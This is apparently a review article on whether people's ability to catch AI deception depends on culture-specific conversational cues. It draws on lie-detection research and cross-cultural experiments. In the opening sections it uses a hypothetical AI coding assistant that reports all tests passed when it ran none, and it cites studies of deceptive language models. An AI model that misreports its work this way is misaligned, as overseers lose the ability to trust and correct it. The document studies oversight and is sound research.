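# Whether human detection of AI deception depends on culturally specific conversational cues

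## Lies, machine authorship and the cues people use to judge them

Human detection of AI deception is people's unaided ability to notice that an AI system is misleading them. Most people interact with AI systems through words, so they have little to judge by except what a system claims and how it phrases the claim. An answer that sounds evasive, too smooth, oddly formal or foreign can make a reader suspicious. Psychologists have studied how people detect deception in each other since the 1940s. More recently, researchers have tested how well readers distinguish machine-written text from human text and, in a few experiments, how well people catch an AI system that lies. Much of this ability depends on learned conversational habits, which differ around the world even though people nearly everywhere use the same chatbots.

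"Detection" covers two separate judgments. Authorship detection is judging whether a machine or a human wrote a text or is replying in a chat. Lie detection is judging whether the source of a statement, human or machine, intends it to mislead.

Recognizing that a machine wrote a message is different from judging whether its claims are true. A bank's chatbot that introduces itself as an automated assistant and gives the correct opening hours is open about being a machine and tells no lies. On a second-hand marketplace, another chatbot might call itself Maria, write like a private seller and correctly state that a bicycle has a new chain. A buyer who realizes that Maria is a machine is right about the authorship, but would be wrong to conclude that the chain is old. An AI coding assistant might tell a programmer that all the tests passed when it ran none. The programmer already knows that the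 assistant is a machine, but that knowledge doesn't reveal that the report is false.

People who oversee an AI system check its behaviour to notice and correct what is wrong, and they are mostly in the programmer's situation. Evidence that readers in some country are good at recognising machine text therefore does not show that they would catch the assistant lying.

### What counts as deception by a machine

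Even for human speakers, no definition of lying is universally accepted, and the dictionary's, which requires a false statement and an intention to deceive, has numerous problems, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception*. Philosophers also disagree about deception in general. Some of those listed in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (2025) restrict it to intentional acts. Others allow a speaker to deceive without believing the claim false, or by leaving someone's mistake uncorrected.

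The dispute is sharper for language models because researchers disagree about whether the models have intentions at all. Some researchers apply the same standard to models as to humans. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a definition from psychology, in which deception is a deliberate attempt to conceal or fabricate facts to create or maintain a belief that the model itself considers false. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) likewise requires that a deceiver privately hold an accurate picture of the facts and mislead someone else. It urges caution in describing models in mental terms when an experiment cannot show both.

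Others define deception by its effects, as biologists do for animals. For Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *AI Deception*, a signal is deceptive when the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the sender's and acts reasonably on it, to the sender's actual or potential benefit. This definition doesn't require intention, but it still depends on what the sender believes. Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, require neither. They count a model's output as deceptive if it communicates the opposite of a truth available to the model, from its training data or the conversation, and if a trusting recipient who acted on it would help the model carry out its instructions. The coding assistant's false report meets this definition if its instructions were to get the code approved that day, since the session record showed that no tests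 ran. An invented book title that doesn't help the model carry out its instructions is a hallucination, or fluent error, though it may mislead a reader just as badly.

A known weakness of defining deception by its effects is that falsehoods produced by chance can qualify. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that tosses one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time, it trades and denies having done so. The denial looks like a cover-up, but a coin toss produced it, regardless of its effect on anyone. To show that a system's falsehoods are selected for their effects, an experimenter has to vary the situation and see whether they become more common when they benefit the system.

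Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, draw a related distinction from research on animals. A stick insect deceives passively, through the shape of its body. A dog may whine at the door only because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs to influence what an opponent believes, and the paper uses the term "tactical" deception only for cases like this. Telling a bluff from a habit means checking whether the behaviour changes when the target's beliefs change.

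A false "All tests passed" does the reader the same harm whether a plan, a habit or chance produced it, and the wording may be identical. Defining deception by its effect is therefore enough for studying whether people catch false statements. The mechanism still matters in one way, because a tactical deceiver can fit its wording to a particular listener, including the listener's culture, while a habit left over from training keeps whatever manner the training gave it.

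### Cues, and how much they are worth

A cue is an observable feature of what someone says or how they say it that a judge takes as evidence. Examples include a long pause, a missing detail and a hedge (a softening phrase such as "as far as I know"). Cue validity is how well a cue separates lies from truths, or machine text from human text. Cue use is how much judges rely on a cue, whether or not it is valid.

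In *Why Do Lie-Catchers Fail?*, Hartwig and Bond (2011) use correlations to measure the validity of cues to lies between people and how judges use those cues. A cue's validity is its correlation with actual lying, and its use is its correlation with judges' verdicts of lying. Both range from −1 to 1, and a negative value means that more of the cue is associated with truth, or with a verdict of truth.

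People use detail roughly as they should. Truthful accounts contain more of it (−.20), and judges believe detailed accounts more (−.37). Seeming competent had one of the strongest links with being believed (−.59) but practically none with honesty (−.02), which is a problem because AI systems sound competent about nearly everything. Verbal immediacy, a direct style with active verbs in the present tense, goes with truth a little (−.16), but Hartwig and Bond found no significant link between it and judges' verdicts. The figures linking competence and immediacy to honesty come from three samples of speakers each, so neither is precise.

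Asking people which cues they look for is a poor way to measure which cues they use. People commonly name averted eyes as the mark of a liar, yet eye contact correlated with verdicts at only −.15. In *I Told You So!*, Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer (2026) asked 246 people about 17 verbal cues. Respondents split almost evenly over whether liars give less detail (35%) or more (37%), although verdicts in Hartwig and Bond's data were clearly related to detail. Most (57%) thought that liars add superfluous details, but the research evidence for this is inconsistent.

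Do people fail to catch lies because they use the wrong cues, or because the right ones are weak? Hartwig and Bond answered by splitting accuracy, again as a correlation, into a product:

accuracy = (how well cues predict lying) × (how well cues predict verdicts) × (how closely the two predictions match)

.21 = .36 × .63 × .93

The match of .93 means that people, taken together, rely on about the right cues. The smallest factor is the .36, so the main problem is that liars and honest speakers behave too much alike. Hartwig and Bond calculated the .93 from the other figures rather than measuring it, and had to assume that the errors of the two predictions are unrelated. If the errors are slightly related, as in studies of other kinds of judgment, the match falls to between .73 and .86, but weak cues are still the bigger limit.

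### When a cue belongs to a culture

Idioms and politeness norms come up repeatedly in this subject. An idiom is a fixed phrase whose meaning does not follow from its words. For example, a German who wishes someone luck talks of pressing thumbs, while an English speaker talks of crossing fingers. A politeness norm is a community's shared expectation about how to show respect or avoid offence. An Iranian shopkeeper, for instance, may answer a question about the price by saying that the goods are worth nothing, although both sides know that the customer will pay. The statement is literally false but does not mislead anyone who knows the norm.

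Register is the variety of language suited to a situation, such as "We regret to inform you" in a letter and "sorry, no luck" to a friend. A dialect is the variety that belongs to a region or social group, with its own grammar and vocabulary. In Irish English, "I'm after eating my dinner" means that the speaker has just eaten, but a Londoner may think the speaker still wants to eat.

A cue is culturally specific if its frequency, meaning or validity differs between communities. Pronouns, for example, differ in frequency. Researchers have found that English speakers use fewer personal pronouns when lying. But Spence, Villar and Arciuli (2012) point out in *Markers of Deception in Italian Speech* that Italian and Spanish speakers normally express the pronoun only 20 to 30% of the time, so a rate that would seem suspiciously low to an English listener can be normal in those languages. The shopkeeper's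 reply and the Irish dinner are examples of cues that differ in meaning.

Differences in a cue's validity, or how well it indicates lying, are harder to notice. People in two imaginary towns, Northam and Southam, might hedge equally often and understand hedges in the same way. But if liars and honest people hedge at the same rate in Northam, while liars do most of the hedging in Southam, then a hedge is evidence of lying only in Southam. A visitor could live in both towns for years without noticing this difference.

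Studies rarely measure culture directly and usually use nationality or language instead, because both are easy to record. But people of the same nationality differ in region, class, age and religion, and English speakers include both a lawyer in Lagos and a teenager in Glasgow. Someone judging statements in a second language may also miss a lie because of limited vocabulary, regardless of local customs. Spence and colleagues note that some deception studies do not state which language the speakers lied in, so readers have to infer it from the laboratory's location. Spence and colleagues also leave open how far differences between languages in grammar or pausing are cultural.

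### Accuracy, sensitivity and response bias

*Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) pooled 206 reports with 24,483 judges and found that they correctly told lies from truths 54% of the time on average, where guessing would give 50%. The judges assessed strangers in real time, without training or aids. They recognised 61% of truths but only 47% of lies. This gap reflects truth bias, the tendency to judge statements true more often than the evidence warrants. Judges called about 56% of messages true, although most of the studies used equal numbers of lies and truths. The analysis included only reports written in English, so the 54% average does not fully represent people worldwide.

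In one of their comparisons, judges who had only a written transcript detected lies about as well as judges who saw and heard the speaker, and both groups did better than judges who watched silent video. Most of the cues people can use seem to be in the words, which makes the result directly relevant to typed conversation.

A single percentage mixes skill with trust. Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain how to separate the two. Call it a hit when a judge calls a lie a lie, and a false alarm when a judge calls a truth a lie. If H is the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, then

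d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the mean, so z(.50) is 0, z(.84) is about 1 and z(.16) is about −1. Sensitivity, d′, is how well a judge tells two classes apart, regardless of any leaning towards one answer. It is zero for someone who cannot tell lies from truths. Response bias, c, measures that leaning. When the task is to detect lies, a positive c means the judge leans towards answering "true", and a negative c means the judge leans towards "lie". When the task is to detect machine authorship, a positive c means a leaning towards "human" and a negative c a leaning towards "machine".

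Take three invented judges who each hear 100 lies and 100 truths:

| Judge | Lies called lies | Truths called lies | Correct overall | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 69 | 31 | 69% | 0.99 | 0.00 |
| Ben | 50 | 16 | 67% | 0.99 | 0.50 |
| Chloe | 50 | 31 | 59.5% | 0.50 | 0.25 |

For Ben, z(.50) = 0 and z(.16) = −0.99, which gives a d′ of 0.99 and a c of 0.50. He distinguishes lies from truths as well as Ana does, but he catches 19 fewer lies because he is more trusting. Counting only the lies caught would make him look like the worse judge. Chloe catches the same number of lies as Ben, but her sensitivity is half his because she accuses more honest people.

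The right remedy depends on whether sensitivity or response bias has changed. Stanislaw and Todorov mention factory inspectors who find fewer faulty items as a shift goes on. This is usually caused by a change in response bias, and the remedies based on this finding would fail if the cause were a drop in sensitivity. They also caution that d′ is independent of bias only if the evidence for the two classes follows bell curves of equal spread, and the equal spread is often doubtful.

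People are poor at detecting lies by this measure. The mean d′ in Bond and DePaulo's collection was 0.24. Bogaard and colleagues also had their 246 participants judge statements. The participants showed a truth bias, judging 59% of the truths and 38% of the lies correctly, for a d′ of about zero. Bond and DePaulo also found that their studies differed much more in how suspicious the judges were than in how well they told lies from truths. So if judges in one country catch fewer lies than judges in another, the first explanation to rule out is a difference in trust.

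Cultural differences in cues can affect a listener's tendency to judge speakers as lying (c) or their ability to distinguish lies from truth (d′). Spence and colleagues cite evidence that Russian speakers pause for longer than English speakers in informal speech. A listener who treats long pauses as a sign of lying will therefore accuse more Russian speakers, whether or not they are lying, which changes c without necessarily changing d′. Relying on a cue that is valid only in the listener's own culture lowers d′ when they judge speakers from other cultures.

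### The argument under test

Transfer is the carrying over of detection skill from one culture, language or community to another. The worry that culture weakens human oversight of AI comes down to an argument with five premises:

1. People rely on conversational cues when they judge whether a speaker is lying or is a machine.
2. The cues, or people's reading of them, differ by culture.
3. Detection skill therefore transfers only in part.
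4. A model trained on one community's manners is therefore harder to catch in some other communities.
5. Oversight that relies on people noticing is therefore weaker in those communities.

The training in the fourth premise is chiefly post-training, the later stages in which example answers and ratings shape how a model talks.

Each of these inferences can fail. Communities may interpret a cue differently and all interpret it badly, in which case people have little accuracy to lose when they judge speakers from another community. By Hartwig and Bond's product, if the match between the cues people use and the valid ones fell from .93 to .50 in a foreign setting, accuracy at detecting lies would drop from an already weak correlation of .21 to one of .11. Machine-written text may carry stronger cues than lies do. If so, accuracy at detecting authorship could fall further, but that would not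 show that people had become worse at detecting the coding assistant's false report.

"Harder to catch" could also mean either that people are worse at telling lies from truths (lower sensitivity) or that they are more inclined to believe what they are told (bias). A community that trusts chatbots more will miss more of their lies, even if it can tell lies from truths as well as any other community. That would not support the claim about transfer, but the missed lies would still weaken oversight.

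## How lies differ in wording from one culture to another

Researchers can test whether cues differ by culture by comparing the wording of true and false statements from speakers in several cultures, without asking anyone to judge whether the statements are lies. In *Cross-cultural verbal deception*, Leal, Vrij and colleagues (2018) call a feature a culturally specific cue to deceit only if its validity (how well it distinguishes lies from truths) differs between cultures. A difference in frequency alone is not enough. In the extreme case, the same feature indicates lying in one culture and truthfulness in another.

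### Why liars' wording might differ

Most of this research sorts cultures by how far their norms stress personal autonomy (individualism) or ties to the group (collectivism). Researchers usually use national scores from surveys begun by the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede, in which a higher score means a more individualist country. The United States scores 91, India 48 and China 20.

In English-language studies, liars tend to say "I" less and "he", "she" and "they" more. The usual explanation is that they are distancing themselves from the lie. In *Culture moderates changes in linguistic self-presentation and detail provision when deceiving others* (2017), Taylor, Larner and colleagues point out that this explanation assumes liars worry mainly about personal blame. Liars who worry more about their family or group might keep other people out of the false story, and so say "I" more and "they"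 less.

They make a similar argument about memory. People from individualist backgrounds tend to recall what they saw, heard and felt, while people from collectivist backgrounds tend to recall relationships and what the group did. An invented story lacks some of the detail a real memory would supply, so lies should contain less perceptual detail than true accounts when told by individualists, and less social detail when told by collectivists.

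Another theory draws on the anthropologist Edward Hall's distinction between low-context communication, in which speakers spell out their meaning, and high-context communication, in which they leave much of it to the situation and shared knowledge. For instance, Korean speakers often omit pronouns, and Chinese speakers sometimes rely on context to show whether an event is past or future. Researchers usually class Britain as low-context and Chinese and Arab cultures as high-context. Hall's distinction predicts differences between honest speakers as much as between liars, whereas Taylor's argument predicts that lying itself changes people's wording in opposite directions in different cultures.

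### Pronouns and details in four communities

To test these predictions, Taylor and colleagues recruited 320 adults through community and religious centres in north-west England. There were four groups of 80, who described themselves as Black African, South Asian, White European and White British. All but the White British participants were first-generation immigrants. Each person wrote one true and one false account in English. Half of the accounts were about experiences and half were about opinions. The researchers promised the writer and the centre £5 each if a partner mistook the false account for the true one.

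A word-counting program then calculated what percentage of each text was first-person pronouns, third-person pronouns, perceptual words, social words and emotional words. For each category, the researchers subtracted the percentage in a writer's true account from the percentage in the same writer's false one.

The predictions held for lies about experiences. When lying, White British participants used fewer first-person and more third-person pronouns, and gave fewer perceptual and more social details. Black African participants changed in the opposite directions. The other two groups fell in between, with South Asian participants closer to the Black African group and White European participants closer to the White British. Neither trend appeared for lies about opinions. The researchers had also expected collectivist liars to show emotion differently, but all the groups used more positive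 and fewer negative words when lying, and they did so only for lies about opinions.

The trends are weak. The correlation between a writer's place in the order of groups and the change in wording was about .15 for each type of pronoun and for perceptual words, and about .25 for social words. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that an interviewer would probably struggle to notice such differences. They still suggest that investigators treat more frequent first-person pronouns from a "North African" suspect as a sign of lying. Their data can't support that advice. The Black African participants came from seven countries, none in North Africa, and more than half were from Zimbabwe. An investigator can also infer very little about any one suspect from a correlation of .15.

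*Cross-cultural deception detection* (Taylor, Larner and colleagues, 2014) had earlier reported a sharper contrast. According to the summary in *How researchers can make verbal lie detection more attractive for practitioners* (Vrij, Fisher and Leal, 2022), spatial information was a sign of lying among North African and Pakistani speakers but of truth among Arab and White British speakers. Negations, such as denials, were a sign of lying among Arab and Pakistani speakers and uninformative in the other two groups. Only the spatial cue reversed, and collectivism doesn't explain the reversal, because researchers class both Arab and Pakistani cultures as collectivist. The experiment had 60 participants across the four groups, which is very few for a claim of this kind.

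*Deception detection in text and its relation to the cultural dimension* (Papantoniou, Papadakos and colleagues, 2021) tested these patterns on eleven collections of true and false texts from six countries. Spatial words were associated with lies in Mexican and Romanian texts and with truth in texts by native English speakers, much as the earlier work would predict. But once the analysis accounted for other features, spatial words in the Romanian texts were associated with truth. The results for pronouns were mixed. Positive words were associated with lies in the American and Belgian texts and had no clear association elsewhere, which contradicts the 2017 finding that all groups behaved alike.

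The cleanest comparison by Papantoniou and colleagues used 600 short essays from the United States and 600 from India, all in English, on the same topics and gathered in the same way. Fifteen features separated true from false essays in the American set, but only three did in the Indian set. Most of the American cues stopped working in the Indian set rather than reversing. The researchers suspect that writing in a second language is part of the reason, since it may leave less room for varied expression.

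The kind of lie can matter at least as much as the liar's culture. Americans who argued against their own opinions used "I" less than when they were sincere, while Americans paid to invent hotel reviews used it more than genuine reviewers did.

### How a cultural difference comes to look like a lie

Leal and colleagues compared speakers who each used their own language. They recruited 153 pairs of friends (49 British, 48 Chinese and 56 Arab). The Chinese participants were studying in Britain, and the Arab participants were Israeli citizens recruited at an Israeli university. Honest pairs spent half an hour in a nearby restaurant. Lying pairs took £10 and a data stick from a staff pigeonhole, then prepared an alibi about having lunch in one of the same restaurants. An interviewer from their own ethnic group asked each pair nine questions.

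Of the 16 verbal cues in the results (the abstract counts 17), 12 differed between cultures and only 5 differed between liars and truth-tellers. Honest pairs gave more details and named more sources that an investigator could check, such as a friend who had seen them. Lying pairs made more jokes, explained their actions more, and insisted more often that the outing was perfectly normal.

British pairs talked most, averaging 118 details per interview, compared with 69 for Chinese pairs and 76 for Arab pairs. They also voiced agreement with each other about 17 times, compared with about four times for Chinese and Arab pairs. Truth-tellers gave more details than liars in every group, but British liars (95 details) still gave more than honest Chinese pairs (78) or honest Arab pairs (88).

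Suppose that an investigator has learned from British pairs to suspect any account with fewer than 118 details, the midpoint between British liars and British truth-tellers. Another has learned from Chinese pairs, whose midpoint is 69. If the counts in each group follow a bell curve with the averages and spreads that Leal and colleagues reported, the two rules would perform roughly as follows:

| Rule learned from | Applied to | Lies called lies | Truths called lies | d′ | c |
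|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British pairs | British pairs | 78% | 33% | 1.20 | −0.16 |
| British pairs | Chinese pairs | 97% | 94% | 0.35 | −1.73 |
| Chinese pairs | Chinese pairs | 61% | 37% | 0.61 | 0.02 |
| Chinese pairs | British pairs | 20% | 9% | 0.52 | 1.09 |

An investigator who applies the British rule to Chinese pairs will judge nearly all of them to be lying, whether or not they are. Applying the Chinese rule to British pairs misses four out of five liars, because even their lies sound richly detailed by Chinese standards. In both cases response bias, c, changes most, and the investigator could correct most of that change by learning what is normal for the speakers. Some of the problem would remain, because detail separated liars from truth-tellers less well among the Chinese pairs even under their own rule.

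Nobody in the experiment applied such a rule, and real listeners don't count details. Leal and colleagues still expect listeners to make the same mistake, because people tend to find behaviour suspicious when it violates their expectations. An investigator used to British couples who finish each other's stories may wonder why a Chinese couple does not.

Evidence for culturally specific cues to deceit was much weaker. After the researchers controlled for how much each pair said, only interruptions differed significantly between cultures as a sign of lying. British liars interrupted each other about nine times and honest British pairs about five, while the other groups showed no reliable difference. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 15 such tests, although a joint test of all 15 was also significant. Leal and colleagues call the pattern erratic. Their comparison was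 also unavoidably weakened because each culture had its own interviewer and the coders read the Chinese and Arabic interviews in translation.

### Cues that several cultures share

If inventing a story takes more mental effort than remembering one, liars everywhere should give less detailed accounts. Dando, Taylor and Sandham (2023), in *Cross cultural verbal cues to deception*, tested this with 48 British people who spoke only English and 88 Indian students in Britain whose first language was Hindi. The researchers asked everyone to deliver a package inside a university building. Honest participants spent about 15 minutes in the café with a member of the research team while waiting for the recipient. Liars forged a signature and took £5 from a wallet, then had to claim they had been in the café. Half of the Indian students did their interviews in Hindi and half in English.

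Coders counted event details, verifiable sources and complications, which are unprompted additions that make a story less simple, such as asking to change seats because a fridge light was too bright. They also rated the plausibility of each transcript from 1 to 7. These are the averages:

| | Hindi speakers in Hindi: truth / lie | Hindi speakers in English: truth / lie | British speakers: truth / lie |
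|---|---|---|---|
| Event details | 71.4 / 23.7 | 66.5 / 22.8 | 63.0 / 26.8 |
| Complications | 5.4 / 3.1 | 6.1 / 1.2 | 6.3 / 2.0 |
| Verifiable sources | 5.9 / 2.3 | 6.5 / 4.1 | 5.9 / 1.6 |
| Plausibility | 4.4 / 3.8 | 3.9 / 3.1 | 5.2 / 2.9 |

Lying made accounts poorer on every cue, whether the speaker was Indian or British and whether the Indian students used their first or second language. The direction of these differences is more informative than their size, because the gap in event details is far larger than deception research normally finds. This is perhaps because honest participants had spent fifteen minutes in the café and could describe them, while liars had no comparable experience to describe.

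The levels still differed in ways that could mislead a judge. Indian students lying in English named 4.1 verifiable sources on average, above the midpoint between British liars and truth-tellers (3.7). A British interviewer using that midpoint as a cut-off would believe the average liar in this group. Dando and colleagues warn that the best cut-off may differ between cultures.

The difference between truth-tellers and liars shrank most for plausibility. British truth-tellers scored 2.3 points higher than British liars, but the gap was only 0.8 for Indian students speaking English and 0.5 for those speaking Hindi. Plausibility ratings depend on what the rater already knows as well as on the account, and all the raters were British and spoke only English. They may have had a weaker sense of what an Indian student would plausibly say or do, or translation may have removed some of the differences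 between the Hindi accounts.

Other studies support the shared cues. Vrij and colleagues list Arab, Chinese, Russian and South Korean samples in which truth-tellers gave more details than liars, and Hispanic, Russian and South Korean samples in which they gave more complications. They recommend that investigators concentrate on cues like these, which they can use without knowing a speaker's culture. However, Tache, Warmelink and colleagues (2023), in *Cultural differences in the efficacy of unexpected questions, sketching, and timeline methods*, cite a comparison in which the number of details was a weak cue among Korean and Hispanic speakers and no cue among Russians.

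Two experiments found no sign of lying in the wording of either individualist or collectivist participants. They tested questioning techniques that had increased the differences between liars and truth-tellers in Western samples. In the first experiment, 132 students in England who spoke English as a second language described their next trip home, truthfully or not, and answered both predictable and unexpected questions. Lying had no effect on their use of "I", "we", or words about thinking and social life. Participants from collectivist countries said "we" less than those from individualist ones, the opposite of what was expected.

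In the second experiment, participants collected some exam papers, then drew the meeting place and built a timeline of events. Liars and truth-tellers didn't differ in how many objects, people or actions they included. This is weaker evidence against the shared cues than it first appears, because everyone had walked the same route and met the same person, so liars could use a real memory. The researchers had also planned for 112 participants, but lost data left them with 96 sketches and 75 timelines to analyse.

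Tache and colleagues also found that the individualism score of a participant's home country barely correlated with the values the participant expressed on a questionnaire. The immigrants in the study may have been unusual for their countries or may have changed after moving, or the score and the questionnaire may measure different things. In any of these cases, a study that assigns people to a culture by birthplace can easily miss a real cultural effect or attribute it to the wrong cause.

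### Content cues and style cues

These studies examine roughly two kinds of cues. Content cues concern what an account says, including how detailed and plausible it is and whether it contains facts that someone could check. Style cues concern how the speaker says it, including pronouns, negations, emotional words and the back-and-forth of conversation. The distinction is blurred because researchers often measure content by counting words. Spatial detail, the cue that reversed in the 2014 experiment, is really a content cue. Leal and colleagues, with a larger sample and human coders, found more spatial detail in honest accounts in all three of their groups, although the difference among the Arab pairs was not significant on its own.

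Content cues have so far been more consistent across cultures than style cues. In the cultures studied, more detailed accounts have usually been true. The proposed reason is that inventing details takes effort, which applies to people generally, though not to text that a language model writes. Pronouns and emotional words have been linked to lying in one study and to truth, or to neither, in another, with results varying between countries, kinds of lie and studies of similar people. Even so, some style cues may be widespread. Papantoniou and colleagues report that Pérez-Rosas and Mihalcea found more negation and more references to other people in lies from the United States, India, Mexico and Romania. Chinese players of a deception game also used more third-person pronouns when lying, as Western liars do, although Taylor's theory predicts that collectivists would not.

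Content cues point in the same direction across cultures, but the normal amount of each cue varies. This variation matters because most verbal cues that researchers have tested are signs of truth (Deeb, Evans and Vrij, 2023, *Contextualizing interviews to detect verbal cues to truths and deceit*), and someone from a culture of brief answers lacks those signs even when honest. Vrij and colleagues suggest having the same person describe an event twice, the second time after hearing a model of a very detailed answer, because truth-tellers then add more complications than liars do. Comparing each speaker's two accounts should remove much of the difference between talkative and reticent cultures, though liars who know that detail is convincing can invent more of it.

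The evidence is modest. Most participants were students or immigrants in Britain, many of them using a second language, and two overlapping groups of British researchers ran most of the experiments. The studies establish fairly well that honest speakers in different cultures differ in how much they say. They give moderate support to the claim that lies contain less detail across cultures, but only weak support to the claim that lying changes phrasing in opposite directions in different cultures. On this evidence, the main danger for a listener abroad is misjudging what is normal there, which would show up first as misplaced suspicion or trust.

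## How well people detect lies told by speakers from another culture

Someone who misjudges what is normal in another culture should make mistakes when judging whether its speakers are lying. Few researchers have tested this. In 2021, George and Robb listed only five published experiments in *Comparing Australians’ and Americans’ Abilities to Detect Deception across Cultures*, and added a sixth. In these experiments, people judge recordings of liars and honest speakers from their own country or another.

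Researchers have two rival hypotheses. According to the universal cue hypothesis, liars behave in similar ways everywhere, so people should detect a foreigner's lies about as well as a compatriot's. According to the specific-discrimination hypothesis, people learn how to lie and how to spot lies along with their language and customs, so they should do much worse with foreigners.

### Americans and Jordanians

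Charles Bond and colleagues ran the first of these experiments in 1990. They filmed Americans and Jordanians telling lies and truths, then showed the recordings without sound to other students from both countries. According to Taylor's article *Communicating across cultures*, the students were right about 56% of speakers from their own country but only 49% of speakers from the other. Differences in how easy the speakers were to read can't explain the gap, because students from both countries judged the same speakers.

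Judges in both countries tended to distrust speakers who avoided eye contact or paused while speaking. If those habits had been valid signs of lying in both places, some of the judges' accuracy should have carried over to speakers from the other country. If the judges' small advantage with compatriots, seven percentage points, was more than luck, it must therefore have come from something else they had learned at home.

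In 2000, Bond and Atoum reported experiments that added Indian speakers and judges and used recordings with sound. This time they concluded that people can detect lies across cultures. According to George and Robb's summary, Americans and Jordanians were still better at judging their compatriots than at judging each other, but all three nationalities did equally well with the Indian speakers. George and Robb think sound explains the change from 1990. That is plausible, since later judges also did badly with silent video, but comparing separate experiments can't isolate the effect of sound.

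Taylor nevertheless writes that researchers have found the 1990 pattern "time and time again", and according to an article from CREST, a security research centre, people judging speakers from another culture detect lies at below-chance accuracy. The results of the later experiments are much more mixed than either account suggests.

### The same recordings with different judges

*The Effects of Communication Media and Culture on Deception Detection Accuracy* (George, Gupta and colleagues, 2018) compared the United States, Spain and India. Students in each country exaggerated their achievements in a scholarship application and then answered an interviewer's questions about it. Their résumés showed which claims were false. From each country's interviews, the researchers took 32 excerpts, half of them honest, and presented them as video with sound, silent video, sound alone or a transcript. Each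 judge assessed one country's set.

*Detecting deception across media and cultures* (George, 2018), a summary for managers, reports that judges could detect lies by foreigners, even in a language they didn't understand. They did worst with silent video and about equally well with the other three formats. The judges named 23 cues that had made them suspicious, and they mostly relied on the same ones whatever their nationality. The most common were the tone or pitch of the voice, fidgeting and vague answers. George takes these findings as support for the universal cue hypothesis.

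Americans also did better with foreigners than with other Americans, which seems to suggest an advantage in judging outsiders. Preliminary results in George (2013), *Culture, Media, and Deception Detection*, point to a simpler explanation. They show the percentage of correct judgments for several groups of judges, including one in Jamaica:

| Judges | American recordings | Spanish recordings | Indian recordings in English | Indian recordings in Hindi |
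|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spaniards | 55.5% | 63.9% | – | – |
| Americans (Spanish study) | 51.7% | 64.7% | – | – |
| Iowa | 51.9% | – | 59.5% | 54.9% |
| Ohio | 51.6% | 60.7% | 60.8% | 54.9% |
| Jamaica | 51.0% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 54.9% |

The American speakers in this set were the hardest for every group to judge, so Americans seemed better at judging foreigners and Spaniards seemed better at judging their compatriots. A fair test of transfer compares different judges on the same recordings, and here it shows hardly any advantage in judging speakers from one's own culture. Americans judged the Spanish speakers as well as Spaniards did, and Spaniards judged the American speakers slightly better than Americans did. A judge who leans towards neither answer has a d′ of about 0.7 when 64% of their answers are right and about 0.1 when 52% are.

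The sixth experiment gave a similar result. George and Robb had 19 Australian and 35 American students judge excerpts from either Australian or American recordings. The Australians correctly judged 57% of the Australian excerpts and the Americans 56%. Both groups did no better than guessing on the American excerpts, at 50% and 51%. This is a lenient test of whether lie detection transfers between cultures, because the two countries are similar. George and Robb added up the differences between countries on five of Hofstede's cultural scores and got 16 for the United States and Australia, compared with 139 for the United States and India.

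They also counted any accuracy of 50% or more as successful detection, without a statistical test. A group of judges who guessed would pass about half the time. Their evidence for the universal cue hypothesis therefore shows more convincingly that foreigners do about as well as compatriots than that either group does well. Judges were right about 60% of the excerpts with sound and picture, but only 47% of the transcripts, which is discouraging for anyone who has only text to go on. The earlier study of three countries found no such difference.

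Differences in how hard the recordings were to judge can't explain every result. When Al-Simadi tested Jordanians and Malaysians in 2000, each group did better with the other's speakers than with its own, the reverse of Bond's first finding. George reports that judges detected 57% of lies between cultures and 52% within them. If these percentages cover only lies, the judges may have just been more suspicious of foreigners. George and Robb suggest that such suspicion could improve detection, but it would also lead judges to accuse more honest people.

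Language might also matter. Law, Jackson and colleagues (2018), in *It's the deceiver, not the receiver*, showed 123 students in Sydney twelve recordings of people speaking German, which the students couldn't understand. The students were right 45.4% of the time, significantly worse than chance. In Germany, 117 native speakers judged 18 recordings and were right 55.7% of the time. Only three recordings appeared in both studies, so the ten-point difference may reflect the choice of recordings rather than an advantage for native speakers.

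The choice of recordings could easily produce a gap that large. Only 19% of the Sydney students judged one recording correctly, while 70% judged another correctly. Among the German judges, accuracy ranged from 18% to 90% across recordings. Law and colleagues suggest, as earlier research did, that some people look honest when they lie and others look shifty when they tell the truth.

Law and colleagues' main finding was that individual judges didn't differ reliably in skill. They measured how consistently each judge performed across recordings, using a statistic that researchers usually want to be at least .70. It was .15 in Sydney and .03 in Germany, so a judge who did well with some speakers was hardly more likely than anyone else to do well with others. This suggests that people have little individual skill at lie detection to apply to speakers from other cultures. It doesn't show that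 native and foreign judges are equally accurate, because Law and colleagues analysed the two groups separately.

### Suspicion of people speaking a second language

In *An Investigation of Accuracy and Bias in Cross-Cultural Lie Detection*, Castillo, Tyson and Mallard (2014) measured sensitivity and response bias separately. They showed 71 Australian students 24 recordings of people answering questions about a staged computer crime. Eight recordings were of Australians, eight of Colombians speaking Spanish and eight of Colombians speaking English as a second language. Half the speakers in each set were lying. Some students watched with sound and others without.

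| Speakers | Lies called lies | Truths called lies | d′ with sound / without | c with sound / without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australians | 25% | 49% | −0.43 / −0.73 | 0.36 / 0.27 |
| Colombians in Spanish | 40% | 33% | 0.16 / 0.16 | 0.38 / 0.24 |
| Colombians in English | 58% | 58% | 0.17 / −0.16 | −0.17 / −0.21 |

The students were no worse at telling lies from truths when the speakers were foreign. They did worst with other Australians, accusing honest ones about twice as often as liars. Castillo and colleagues checked these recordings and found nothing odd. Each set had only four liars and four honest speakers, so a few honest people who look shifty could produce this result. George and Robb count the experiment among those in which people successfully detected foreigners' lies, but the average d′ for the Colombian recordings was only 0.08.

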